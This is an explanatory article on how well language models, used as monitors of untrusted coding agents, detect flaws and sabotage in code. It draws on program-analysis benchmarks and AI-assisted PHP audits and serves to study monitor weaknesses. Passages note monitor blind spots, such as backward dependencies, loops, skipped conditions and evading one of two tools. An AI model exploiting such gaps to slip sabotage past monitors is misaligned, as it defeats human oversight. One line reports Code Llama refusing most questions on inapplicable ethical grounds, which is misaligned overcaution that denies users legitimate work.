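# What language models miss when they screen code for sabotage

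## How a model screens code, and the terms needed

Software companies now let language models write much of their code, and increasingly they have a second language model check it. The second model reads each proposed change before it goes into the product and looks for flaws, including sabotage, meaning flaws that the author put there on purpose. How much protection this gives depends on what the model can follow when it reads a program, and on whether a static analyser catches what the model misses. A static analyser, such as CodeQL or Tai-e, is an older kind of tool that examines code by fixed rules without running it.

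A developer gives a task to a coding agent, a language model that can search files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The agent returns a change, which is a list of lines to add and remove. A second model, the monitor, receives the change, usually with the task description and sometimes with some of the surrounding code. It answers with a verdict (safe or unsafe) or a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100. Changes that score below a threshold the developer set beforehand go into the code, and the rest go back to the agent or to a person who decides. The monitor is often a smaller and cheaper model than the agent, since it has to read everything the agent writes. Some safety schemes rely on this arrangement when the developer does not trust the agent.

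### The terms, on one program

The eight lines of C below contain one ordinary bug and every relation between lines that a reviewer must follow to judge it.

```c
1  void fill(int *cells, int count) {
2      for (int i = 0; i <= count; i++) cells[i] = 0; }
3  int main(void) {
4      int table[10];
5      int *row = table;
6      int n = read_number();
7      if (n > 10) n = 10;
8      fill(row, n); }
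```

The program should set the first `n` entries of a table to zero, where `n` is a number the user types. The table has ten entries, and C counts them from 0 to 9. The loop in line 2 should stop before it reaches `count`, but it uses `<=` instead of `<` and runs once too often. If the user types 3, the program clears four entries. If the user types 10, it also writes to entry 10, which does not exist, and overwrites whatever is in memory after the table. This is an off-by-one error, which means that a loop, index or bound is wrong by exactly one step.

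Data flow is the path a value takes from the point where it is computed to another point in the program. The number from line 6 passes through line 7, enters `fill` in line 8 under the new name `count`, and ends in the comparison in line 2. Because `count` never becomes part of the index `i`, it affects the write to `cells[i]` only by deciding whether that write happens. This relation between a statement and the condition that decides whether it runs is called control dependence. Line 7 also contains a control dependence, because the assignment `n = 10` runs only when the user typed a larger number. A reviewer needs both relations to work out that the largest value `count` can have in line 2 is 10.

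Taint is a mark that an analysis puts on data from an untrusted source and then follows through the program. Here the source is `read_number()`, since a user can type anything. The sink is the place where a bad value would do harm, here the loop bound in line 2, which decides how far the program writes. Line 7 is a sanitiser, a step that cleans the data on its way to the sink, and it does this by reducing every large number to 10. A taint analysis that accepts line 7 as a sanitiser reports nothing about this program, which is correct as far as taint goes, because no huge number gets through. The program still contains an arithmetic error, which a reviewer who is good at taint analysis can miss.

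Aliasing means that two names refer to the same object or memory, so that a change through one is visible through the other. In the program, `table`, `row` and `cells` are three names for the same ten entries. Line 2 changes `table` without using that name. No method can work out exactly which names refer to the same memory in every possible program, so static analysers commonly over-approximate by treating names that might share memory as if they do. This avoids misses but causes false alarms.

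The flow from line 8 into line 1 is interprocedural, meaning it crosses from one function into another. A reviewer needs to see both functions to recognize the bug. Lines 1 and 2 don't show how long the table is, or whether `count` is the number of entries or the last valid index. If it is the last valid index, `<=` is correct. A reviewer who sees only lines 3 to 8 finds a careful program that checks its input. Lekssays (2026), in *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis*, describes a larger version of the problem, in which one function sets the size of a block of memory, several layers of code pass the block on, and a distant module makes the unsafe write.

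### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain a flaw. The counts are invented.

| | Monitor warns | Monitor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed change | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless change | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Both figures are needed, since a reviewer that warns about everything has a recall of 100% but a true negative rate of zero. When the developer lowers the threshold on the suspicion score, recall rises or stays the same, and the true negative rate falls or stays the same.

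The false discovery rate is the share of warnings that are wrong. Here it is 49 of 65, or 75%. The rate is high even though the monitor clears 95% of harmless code, because harmless changes outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1. On a test set with 500 flawed and 500 harmless changes, the same monitor would raise 400 correct warnings and 25 false ones, for a false discovery rate of 6%. Researchers often build test sets with far more flaws than ordinary code contains, so the false discovery rate on a benchmark can be much lower than the one a developer would see in daily use.

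Many studies instead report a single number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of warnings that are right (16 of 65). In the example, F1 is 2 × 16 / (2 × 16 + 49 + 4), or about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula does not use the 931 changes that the monitor correctly cleared.

### Why the evidence comes from honest bugs

To measure recall, a researcher needs code with flaws whose location is already known. Such code is plentiful for honest mistakes, because open-source projects publish their security fixes and each fix supplies a flawed version and a repaired one. There is no comparable public collection of sabotage by language models in real projects, so most evidence about monitors comes from vulnerability detection, the older task of finding accidental security flaws.

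Results from vulnerability detection carry over unevenly to screening for sabotage. If a model cannot follow a value from one function into another when nobody has tried to make that difficult, there is little reason to expect it to manage when the flaw is deliberate. A success carries over less well, because someone who plants a flaw chooses its form and place, which nobody does with an honest mistake. Vulnerability tests may also understate how well a monitor would do. A monitor usually knows what task the agent had, and a change unrelated to that task is suspicious whatever its code does. A model given only a function and a question about weaknesses has no such clue. A recall figure from vulnerability detection is therefore evidence about code comprehension, not an estimate of how much sabotage a monitor would catch.

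Some researchers ask models about the underlying relations in code instead of asking whether it is vulnerable. *Exploring Code Analysis* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2023, since extended to models as recent as GPT-5-mini) tested 21 models on nine tasks, using 3,124 code samples in C, Java, Python and Solidity. The best models were strong at syntax, scoring above 90% at turning code into a tree of its grammatical parts. They were weaker at what the paper classes as static semantics, which includes data dependency, taint and aliasing. They scored below 70% on questions about what code does when it runs.

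On the static tasks, Ma and colleagues found three- to fivefold gaps between top-tier and mid-tier models, so using a cheaper model as the monitor may make screening much less reliable. On dependency and taint analysis, F1 ranged from 0 to 1.0 depending on the project, so an average score is a poor guide to performance on a new codebase. The order of difficulty held across model families and sizes, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a sign of "fundamental rather than transient limitations". The evidence for the order is stronger than the evidence that the limitations are permanent, because much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5-mini and scores could rise on every task without changing the order.

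For the static tasks, that study took its answer key from conventional analysers such as Soot, Joern and Slither, and human experts checked it. Such a test can show how closely a model reproduces an analyser's findings, but it is poorly suited to showing where a model detects something the analyser does not.

### What goes wrong in such studies

The published figures also have weaknesses. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that met its criteria at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen of those papers were on vulnerability detection. The researchers looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. Authors had openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls in their papers. Papers on finding and repairing vulnerabilities had the highest average rates of pitfalls.

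Data leakage is the pitfall with the clearest effect on scores. A model's training data may already include the flawed function, the fix and the discussion around both, in which case a correct answer comes partly from memory. Evertz and colleagues tested this by deliberately including a fifth of the test data in a model's fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and further leakage raised it almost in proportion. A gain of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two competing tools. The experiment covers only leakage that the researchers controlled. For a commercial model, people outside the company that trained it usually can't tell how much of a test set was in the training data.

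Wrong labels can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. The pitfall that Evertz and colleagues define concerns labels written by a language model, which can look right but contain subtle errors. Labels from other sources can be wrong too, because some collections mark every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, though a fix may also tidy up harmless code nearby. Correcting the labels can change the results even when the monitor's output stays the same. If ten of the 49 false alarms in the invented table were real flaws that the labels had missed, the false discovery rate would be 60% instead of 75%, and recall would be 26 of 30, or 87%.

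Models may also see code without the context needed to judge it. About 49% of the vulnerable functions that Evertz and colleagues examined are longer than 512 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and 29% are longer than 1,024. A model with a window of 512 tokens loses the end of such a function, which may contain the flaw. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this truncation matters mainly for older results, but benchmarks that present single functions still leave out context. Judging such a function is like judging lines 1 and 2 of the little program without lines 3 to 8, and for some of those functions no correct answer exists.

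Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also change a model's score, and not in the same direction for every model. In one task, Ma and colleagues asked models whether a small edit leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. A request to reason step by step lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and raised o1-mini's by 23. Scores can also differ between versions of a model, and a product name such as ChatGPT covers many successive versions. A score therefore belongs to one dated version under one set of instructions, and developers can't assume it holds for whatever model they use as a monitor.

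### One reading or a long search

The reviewer discussed so far is a model that reads a text once and answers. A coding agent can also review code by opening files, following calls, running programs and testing for suspected problems, for hours if necessary. It has only the information about the code that it gathers this way.

Lekssays describes one example, codebadger, a tool that connects a language model to Joern, an analyser that stores a program as a graph of its syntax, its possible execution paths and its dependencies. The model can query the graph for the source of a value and receive only the relevant lines. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used codebadger to examine GGML, a library for numerical computing with 8,667 methods in about 246,000 lines. The agent retrieved the 54 places that allocate memory and more than 300 potentially dangerous operations, then traced the flows between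 them, without reading the whole library. It reported three main problems, including size calculations that can overflow, and twelve lesser ones. In a second trial, an agent found a previously unreported buffer overflow in the image library libtiff and confirmed it by running the program.

These are demonstrations, with no count of what the agent missed, and some of the reasoning around them is weak. Lekssays writes that loading a repository like GGML would take hundreds of millions of tokens, but at ten or fifteen tokens a line, it would take closer to a few million. Lekssays also infers from the model's knowledge cutoff of January 2025 that the model had no prior knowledge of the codebases, but one of them, libxml2, had been public for decades by then. The overflow in libtiff was new, however, and the agent had to trace a value through pointer arithmetic to find it.

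A much larger case came on October 21, 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that both flaws concern what PHP does when a request fails partway. In one, a request runs out of memory while PHP is still preparing internal data, and PHP later treats the half-prepared data as valid. In the other, a fatal error leaves behind a reference to the failed request's memory, and a later request uses that memory after PHP has freed it. Using memory after it has been freed is number 416 in the CWE, a public list of kinds of software weakness. It is a form of aliasing in which an old name still refers to memory that now serves another purpose. To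 see the flaw, a reader has to connect an error in one request with an action in a later one.

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30 and reported the out-of-memory flaw on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on August 24. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used that model with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool, Wiz Atlas.

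Accounts differ on how much of this the models did. The title of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* includes the words "agents uncover critical vulnerabilities". But Calif, whose audit OpenAI paid for, said that it had used generally available models without special tooling, and that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. The firm wrote that simple prompts will not get any model to find every bug, "at least for now".

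The history supports Calif's version to a degree. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the out-of-memory problem in 2024, during repairs after an earlier audit, and the security team discussed possible fixes on and off for months, but nobody had a concrete way to exploit it. In *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) say the models helped to find one. They write that the underlying flaws were decades old, and that proving them exploitable took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could practically manage. With the models, the team built and adapted working demonstrations for several applications within hours.

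For the first flaw, the models helped prove that a known concern was a real danger. That is less than discovering a flaw from nothing, but far more than a monitor does when it scores a change. Researchers working with models traced the full connection between a failed request and the next one through PHP's memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses. But Calif's first report came twelve days into its audit, and no developer can give twelve days of expert attention to each change a coding agent proposes. The case also doesn't provide a recall figure, because nobody knows how many other flaws the same audits missed.

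Between July 1 and the October release, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. These counts give some idea of the work of handling reports, but they don't give a false discovery rate, because a duplicate may describe a real flaw and people sent some of the reports without help from AI. The PHP Foundation does link the growing volume to AI-assisted research. Each report takes time to handle. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a routine in which a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict.

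## Following data and control through a program: the CoRe benchmark

The PHP audits show that people working with models can trace a fault through a large program. They don't show how often a model on its own loses track. To measure that, researchers need code in which someone has already worked out every dependency. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, did this for 180 functions, 60 each in C/C++, Java and Python, and turned the result into 12,553 questions for ten models from 2024 and 2025. (The similarly named *CoRE* (2026) is a different benchmark, about how models follow a program's execution.)

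The functions come from programming contests. Each has 21 to 100 lines and calls only library functions, so no dependency crosses between the program's functions. A simple analysis tool proposed the dependencies. Two of the researchers each spent about 37 minutes per function checking them, and a third settled disagreements. Xie and colleagues considered taking the answers from conventional analysers, as Ma and colleagues did, but decided against it because most analysers describe the intermediate code a compiler produces, not the variables in the source. They also knew of no analyser that handled Python accurately enough.

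### Three relations and three kinds of question

The questions concern data dependence, control dependence and information flow, which combines the other two. Information flows explicitly from one variable to another when the first is used to calculate the second. It flows implicitly when a condition involving the first determines whether the second gets a new value. In the table-clearing program of the previous section, the flow from `count` to the table is implicit. A reviewer who follows only explicit flows would conclude that the user's number doesn't affect the table.

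An invented program of nine lines is enough to try all three kinds of question.

```python
1  limit = 10
2  step = 2
3  bonus = 0
4  total = 0
5  while total < limit:
6      total = total + step + bonus
7      if total > 5:
8          bonus = 1
9  report = total * 2
```

The simplest kind of question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether `limit` in line 1 affects `report` in line 9. `report` has no data dependence on `limit`, because no calculation that leads to `report` uses `limit`. Information still flows from `limit` to `report`, though, because `limit` determines when the loop stops and therefore how large `total` becomes.

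A model that answers yes must also give a complete path. Here the path runs from `limit`, through the condition in line 5, to `total` in line 6, and then to `report`. The step into `total` is implicit and the step into `report` is explicit. A path straight from `limit` to `report` counts as wrong because it leaves out `total`.

In the hardest kind of question, the model gets only a target and must list everything that affects it. To find the data sources of `report`, the model can work backwards from line 9. Line 9 reads `total`, which gets its value from line 6, or from line 4 if the loop never runs. Line 6 reads the old `total`, `step` from line 2, and `bonus`. The value of `bonus` may come from line 3, or from line 8 because the loop returns to line 6 afterwards. So the list has five entries: `step` in line 2, `bonus` in lines 3 and 8, and `total` in lines 4 and 6. For information flow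 there is a sixth, `limit`.

CoRe treats every condition as if it could be either true or false. If line 7 read `if step > 5`, line 8 would never run, because `step` is always 2, but `bonus` in line 8 would still belong on the list. Static analysers over-approximate in the same way, and CoRe instructs the models to do so too.

### Choosing the questions

For each function and each relation, Xie and colleagues chose up to five targets, and for each target up to five real sources and five false ones. To cover different parts of a function, they skipped any variable that was already a source of an earlier target and any line whose nearest conditions overlapped with those of an earlier target.

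CoRe also sets a minimum depth. A target for control dependence must sit at the end of a chain of at least two conditions. A target for data dependence needs only two steps, or a single step from a variable with a different name, so some data questions are short. For information flow, a condition must also control the target or one of its data sources. The false sources are ones a careless reader might pick, such as variables assigned shortly before the target or, for control, other conditions in the same function.

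This selection made the test somewhat harder. On a random set of 400 information-flow questions, Claude 3.5's F1 on yes/no answers was 1 to 3.5 percentage points higher, depending on the language, and its rate of correct paths was 2 to 6 points higher.

### From a yes to a complete list

The main results come from a subset of 1,584 questions, and the models scored about the same on it as on the full set. The first six models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

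| Model | Yes or no (F1, %) | Correct path (%) | Complete list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o3 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 84.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT o4-mini | 86.7 | 60.4 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.2 | 58.4 | 31.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.1 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.3 | 52.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 77.3 | 49.4 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.8 | 41.1 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 43.6 | 14.5 |
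| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 28.5 | 3.3 |

Every model does worse on paths than on yes/no answers, and worse still on lists. Scores also differ by relation. The next table gives the lowest and highest scores among the ten models, in percent.

| Relation | Yes or no (F1) | Correct path | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependence | 63–93 | 40–90 | 3–49 |
| Control dependence | 70–92 | 28–92 | 5–76 |
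| Information flow | 70–95 | 16–69 | 2–27 |

Information flow looks easy in the first column but is clearly the hardest in the other two. Part of the explanation is that, in the subset, the right answer is yes for 58% of the questions on information flow but only 35% of those on data. Always answering yes would give an F1 of 73% on information flow, more than Qwen3's 69.5%. The path scores are harder to get by luck. Xie and colleagues define them over the paths a model gives, but their figures work out as shares of all real dependencies, so a model that misses a dependency also gets no credit for its path. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 96% of the real information flows and gave a correct path for 69%.

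The length of the lists alone lowers the scores. A target has on average 4 sources for control, 7.7 for data and 17 for information flow. If a model had an independent 95% chance of finding each source and never added a wrong one, it would complete only 81% of lists with 4 sources and 42% of lists with 17.

Requiring a complete list is also a strict standard, because a single wrong or missing entry counts as a failure. For a reviewer, a missing entry is much worse than a wrong one. To know whether a dangerous operation is safe, the reviewer has to find every value that can reach it and check each one. An unnecessary entry takes a little extra time to check, but a flow left off the list is never examined, and later steps in the review won't recover it.

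The models differ more by that measure than by their list scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than half of the data lists exactly right, but on average its lists contained 95% of the real sources, and many of its failures were extra entries. On information flow, it found about 90%. Of the information-flow sources Qwen3 listed, 97% were correct, but its lists contained only 20% of the real sources. A person who spot-checked those entries would find almost no errors and might trust the lists despite the missing sources.

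A developer could avoid lists by asking a yes/no question about each variable. The functions in CoRe have about 35 relevant variables each, so this would take dozens of queries for a single operation in a short function. A monitor that reads a change once has to select the connections to check itself, which is closer to making a list than to answering a question about a given pair.

The set-up may have held the scores down. The researchers capped each answer at 2,048 tokens and gave Claude 3.7 a budget of 1,024 for its reasoning, which is not much for seventeen sources. Much stronger models have appeared since, and a monitor built on one of them would probably score higher than the table shows. But real changes involve calls between functions, which CoRe leaves out.

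Two side experiments are relevant to setting up a monitor. When the models were given only the relevant function instead of the whole file, their scores improved by up to 5.7%. Extra code can therefore hurt performance, although a reviewer needs it to see flows between functions. When the researchers asked for a yes or no without a path, the models answered yes less often, which raised precision and lowered recall. Asking a monitor for evidence may therefore make it more likely to report a finding.

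### Loops, early exits and backward steps

Xie and colleagues looked at which features of the code were associated with wrong answers. Length mattered moderately. The rate of correct paths was 8.9 to 15.8% lower for the longest functions (81 to 100 lines) than for the shortest (21 to 40), depending on the model. The number of conditions mattered more, with differences of 24.4 to 44.6%. Longer functions usually have more conditions, and the paper compares the two features separately, so it is unclear how much length matters by itself.

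Early exits, such as `return` and `break`, lowered the rate of complete lists by up to 21.7%. They control whether later lines run, even when the indentation doesn't show it. Suppose line 8 of the program were `break`, and the next line were in the loop but not indented under line 7. That line would run only if the condition in line 7 was false.

Scores dropped most on backward dependencies, where the source comes later in the text than the target, as with `bonus` in line 8 and `total` in line 6. The F1 for yes/no answers on such pairs fell by as much as 49.5% (for Claude 3.7). Someone who reads the nine lines once from top to bottom might think that `total` always grows by 2, but it grows by 3 after it has passed 5. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models favour reading from left to right, which fits the lower scores but can't be established from them alone.

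Adding a worked example of a backward dependency to Claude 3.5's prompt barely changed its scores on data dependence. However, the researchers measured this across all the data questions, so an improvement on only the backward ones might not have shown up.

### Control and data since 2024

The gap between control and data dependence was much wider in earlier models. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and three open models to list all pairs of dependent statements in short programs that the models themselves had written. Measured against the analyser Joern, their F1 scores were between 0.24 and 0.55 for control dependence and between 0.01 and 0.07 for data dependence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to keywords such as `if` and `while`, which mark control dependence, whereas a data dependence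 may run through several assignments and arguments without any such marker.

In CoRe that gap is far smaller. Nine of the ten models still did better on control than on data for yes/no answers, and all ten did for lists, though the control lists are only about half as long. For paths, eight models did better on data. Stronger models mostly go wrong on control paths by leaving out a condition in the middle. GPT o3 invented no links between conditions in the subset, but it gave a correct path for only 78% of the control dependencies. The condition it skips could be the check that keeps the code safe. It is hard to say how much of the change since 2024 is progress, because listing every pair in a program at once is harder than answering about one pair or one target.

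Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, also used Joern as the reference and got very low scores from GPT-4o mini and Gemini. The models wrote out the data flow in a function as a graph, and the score was the number of links it shared with Joern's graph divided by the number of links in either graph. With one example in the prompt, Gemini scored 0.05 for Java and 0.01 for C. Its syntax trees for Java, by contrast, were 93% similar to the correct ones. Telling it to think step by step raised its data-flow score for Java to 0.07 and halved the one for C.

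Some of this is surely due to format. The single example raised Gemini's Java score more than tenfold, and it probably didn't teach the model much about data flow. The study also used simple prompts and no reasoning models. Its other result is more useful for choosing a monitor. Fine-tuning on data flow brought the open model CodeLlama to 0.54 for Java, but training on static analysis didn't make it better at writing, summarizing or translating code, nor did training on those tasks improve its static analysis. A high score on a coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can trace what a program does.

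### From connections to security flaws

A reviewer who knows that one line affects another still has to decide whether the code is safe. *SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) tests these two abilities separately, with 9,401 multiple-choice questions on C code that covers 82 CWE categories. The code comes from Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs, each with a safe and an unsafe version. The structural questions ask whether a change to one element would affect a particular function. The semantic questions present altered code and ask whether the flaw still occurs, which choice of condition removes it without breaking the program, or which variant contains a given weakness.

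GPT-4-turbo answered 63% of the structural questions correctly and 31% of the semantic ones. Llama 3.1 405B scored 69% and 26%. With four answers to choose from, random guessing would give 25%. Worked examples in the prompt raised Llama's score on the semantic questions to 45% but lowered GPT-4-turbo's to 28%. When Li and colleagues asked directly whether the original programs were vulnerable, Llama recognized 87% of the unsafe ones but only 24% of the safe ones.

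The structural scores depended heavily on how many steps separated the two elements. For control flow, GPT-4-turbo was right 81% of the time with one step, 16% with two and 6% with three. The small model Gemma-7B got all 67 of the three-step questions right, but only because it treated every element as connected to every other. It also got all 652 questions about unconnected elements wrong, so its answers would not help a reviewer tell which elements are connected.

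Li and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning about the code. Their best evidence is that many models labeled a program unsafe even when the dangerous statement was on a path that never runs. But they left out reasoning models because of their cost and limited every answer to 50 tokens, so the test measures how older models perform when they must answer at once. A cheap monitor that returns only a suspicion score works under much the same conditions. A monitor that can reason before answering may do considerably better.

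## Taint and aliasing: the LLMCapLens measurements

CoRe tests whether a model can tell that one line affects another. A security reviewer usually has a narrower question, which is whether data from an untrusted source can reach a particular dangerous operation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this in *Exploring Static Taint Analysis in LLMs*. They built LLMCapLens, which generates Java programs and runs them to determine the correct answers. They also ran the analyser Tai-e on the programs to compare the models directly with a conventional tool.

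### Tests built from blocks

Zhao and colleagues drew on two older benchmarks and 16 papers to collect 19 structural features of code that can determine whether taint gets through. Nine concern control flow, such as which branch runs or how often a loop repeats. The other ten mostly concern data, such as which element of a list a line reads, or whether two names refer to the same object. They wrote between four and ten small blocks of Java for each feature, 118 in all, some of which let taint through while others stop it.

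LLMCapLens joins the blocks into longer programs by placing them in sequence or nesting them. A program of depth nine contains nine blocks. The collection has 30,704 programs of 8 to 1,036 lines, and about 2,200 of them each test a single feature. Since the programs are newly generated, their answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

Each block comes with handwritten rules for how its own statements pass taint on. LLMCapLens replaces ordinary values with marked versions, runs the program, and checks whether the value at the sink has the mark. The researchers only had to get the rules right for single statements, because running the program applies them in the order the statements execute. They checked 200 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes.

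LLMCapLens counts only flows that happen when the program runs, so it treats a flow on a branch that never runs as harmless, while CoRe counts it as a real dependency. An analyser that over-approximates by reporting such flows is therefore wrong by LLMCapLens's standard, even though it is right by CoRe's. No tainted value decides a condition in LLMCapLens, so it also leaves out the implicit flows that CoRe includes.

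### One list, line by line

This invented program resembles one of the blocks.

```java
1  List<String> words = new ArrayList<>();
2  words.add("red");
3  words.add(source());
4  words.add("blue");
5  words.remove(0);
6  String word = words.get(1);
7  sink(word);
```

Java counts list positions from 0. The table shows what the list holds after each change.

| After line | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
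|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "red" | | |
| 3 | "red" | tainted text | |
| 4 | "red" | tainted text | "blue" |
| 5 | tainted text | "blue" | |

Line 5 removes "red", and the other two entries move up. Line 6 then reads "blue", so nothing tainted reaches the sink and the program is harmless. Without line 5, line 6 would read the tainted text.

Many analysers keep a single mark for the whole list. Line 3 sets the mark, line 5 doesn't remove it, line 6 passes it on to `word`, and line 7 triggers a warning. To avoid this false alarm, the analyser would have to track the position of every entry through every addition and removal, but in real programs, positions often depend on user input or on a loop that runs an unknown number of times. A single mark takes little computation and never misses a flow through the list. Tai-e's results fit this approach, since it found every real flow in the list tests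 and cleared none of the harmless programs.

An analysis is sound if it includes every flow that could occur. The simplest sound summary of a function lets every input affect every output. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) point out in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* that a tool that always used this summary would probably raise many false alarms.

In real projects, imprecise tracking is only one cause of false alarms. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable program versions from 110 Java projects. They examined by hand 500 false alarms from the ten rules that produced the most. In 36.6% of them, CodeQL had missed a check or constraint that made the code safe, which is close to what happens with the list. In 29.4% the code was not exposed to attack, for example because it was only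 a test. In another 27.6% CodeQL had misjudged who controls a value or who can see the output. In these last two groups the data flow was often real, so more exact tracking would not remove the warning, and a reviewer would need to know how people use the program to recognize the false alarm.

Sajadi and colleagues then wrote refined rules for the patterns they had seen. These removed 81.8% of the 500 false alarms but only 15.8% of everything the ten rules reported, because many of the patterns were specific to one project. Detectors other than CodeQL can also have high false-alarm rates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) uses as test data 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers from two other detectors, and 160 of them were not bugs.

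Over-approximation also does not guarantee that a tool finds the real flaws. The ten CodeQL rules detected only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities they should have covered. An analyser follows data only between the sources and sinks listed in its specifications, which are often incomplete.

### False alarms, loops and switches

In the single-feature tests, GPT-4 Turbo found 97.66% of the true flows but cleared only 49.66% of the harmless programs, so most of its errors were false alarms. Tai-e, an analyser that over-approximates, found 99.4% of the true flows and cleared 45.1% of the harmless programs, averaged over the same 19 features. The two had similar overall rates but failed on different programs. The table gives the true negative rate for some of the features.

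| What decides whether taint arrives | Tai-e | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Two names for one object | 0% | 100% |
| Position in a list | 0% | 56% |
| A constant the reader can work out | 0% | 56% |
| Number of passes through a `while` loop | 0% | 17% |
| Number of passes through a `for` loop | 0% | 6% |
| Which branch of a `switch` runs | 72% | 22% |
| Which of several methods a call reaches | 67% | 22% |
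| Which of several objects of one class | 100% | 22% |

Tai-e cleared nothing on eight of the 19 features, most of which depend on exact values. It did much better than GPT-4 Turbo at distinguishing between objects of the same class, which an analyser can do by fixed rules.

Tai-e and GPT-4 Turbo make different errors, so a combination would do better than either alone. If both were tested on comparable programs, the published rates imply that dropping a warning whenever either tool cleared the program would clear at least 68% of the harmless programs and miss at most 3% of the true flows. This applies to honest code, whereas a saboteur would only have to get a flaw past one of the two.

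DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the group, had the highest average accuracy, 88.54%. Its tests were also harder, with depths of up to 20 blocks, compared with nine for the other models. But it took 22 seconds per program on average and sometimes more than 300. Several of the other models scored close to 50%, which a reviewer can get by always giving the same answer. Code Llama refused to answer 447 of 594 questions on ethical grounds that didn't apply.

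Loops were the most common difficulty. In some tests, taint reaches the sink only if a loop makes a certain number of passes, so the model has to count them or find a shortcut. DeepSeek-R1 was 97% accurate on `for` loops but only 70% accurate on the equivalent `while` loops. It scored 73% on `switch` branches. In Java, execution continues from one branch of a `switch` into the next unless a `break` stops it, so the model has to notice the `break` as well as pick the right branch.

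DeepSeek-R1's lowest score, 59%, was on calls with several possible targets. In Java, the method that a call such as `shape.draw()` runs depends on the object's class. The reader has to work out which object `shape` refers to at that point and then find its class's version of `draw`.

A preliminary experiment in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also suggests that models have more trouble with run-time values than with program structure. A DeepSeek model made 1,257 claims about short Python programs. None of the 337 claims about structure was wrong, and the few errors concerned values such as loop counts. Interval analysis, a conventional method that tracks the range of values each variable can take, addresses part of this problem.

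Zhao and colleagues also tested all 171 pairs of features. Most pairs were not much harder than single features, but loops combined with functions called from several places were much harder. Comments in the code also affected the models' verdicts.

### Two names for one object

To handle aliasing, an analyser computes a points-to set for each name, which contains all the objects the name may refer to. A four-line example shows how this works.

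```java
1  Box a = new Box();
2  Box b = new Box();
3  Box c = urgent ? a : b;
4  c.text = source();
```

Line 1 creates a box and puts it in `a`'s set. Line 2 puts a second box in `b`'s set. Line 3 makes `c` refer to the first box if `urgent` is true and to the second if it is false. The analyser usually can't determine which, so it copies both sets into `c`'s set. Two names may be aliases if their sets overlap. Here `c` may be an alias of `a` or of `b`, but `a` and `b` are never aliases of each other.

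Line 4 puts untrusted text in one of the boxes, and the analyser has to assume it could be either box. If a later line sends `a.text` to a sink, the analyser warns, even if `urgent` is false in every run. In a longer program, the analyser keeps copying sets along the assignments until no set grows.

Many pointer analyses also ignore the order of statements. If a fifth line replaced the text in the box with a harmless constant, such an analysis would still treat the box's text as tainted. Kishor and colleagues note that ignoring order keeps the analysis sound when parts of the program run at the same time.

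Mistakes in points-to sets can spread. *Enhancing Semantic Understanding in Pointer Analysis using Large Language Models* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that copies a list of arguments and returns the copy. An analysis that doesn't separate the calls to this function merges the arguments of all its callers. Each caller then appears to receive the others' data and pass it on to further functions. Keeping the calls apart avoids this but takes more time and memory. Cheng and colleagues propose using a language model to recognize such functions, so that the analyser can treat them like standard copying routines, but they have not measured how well this would work.

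Aliasing was among the features that language models handled best in LLMCapLens, though it might seem hard for them because line 4 changes a box without mentioning `a` or `b`. GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus all scored 100% on the aliasing tests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 94.5%. Tai-e found every true flow in these tests but cleared none of the harmless programs, so the models did better than it did on the task for which researchers developed pointer analysis.

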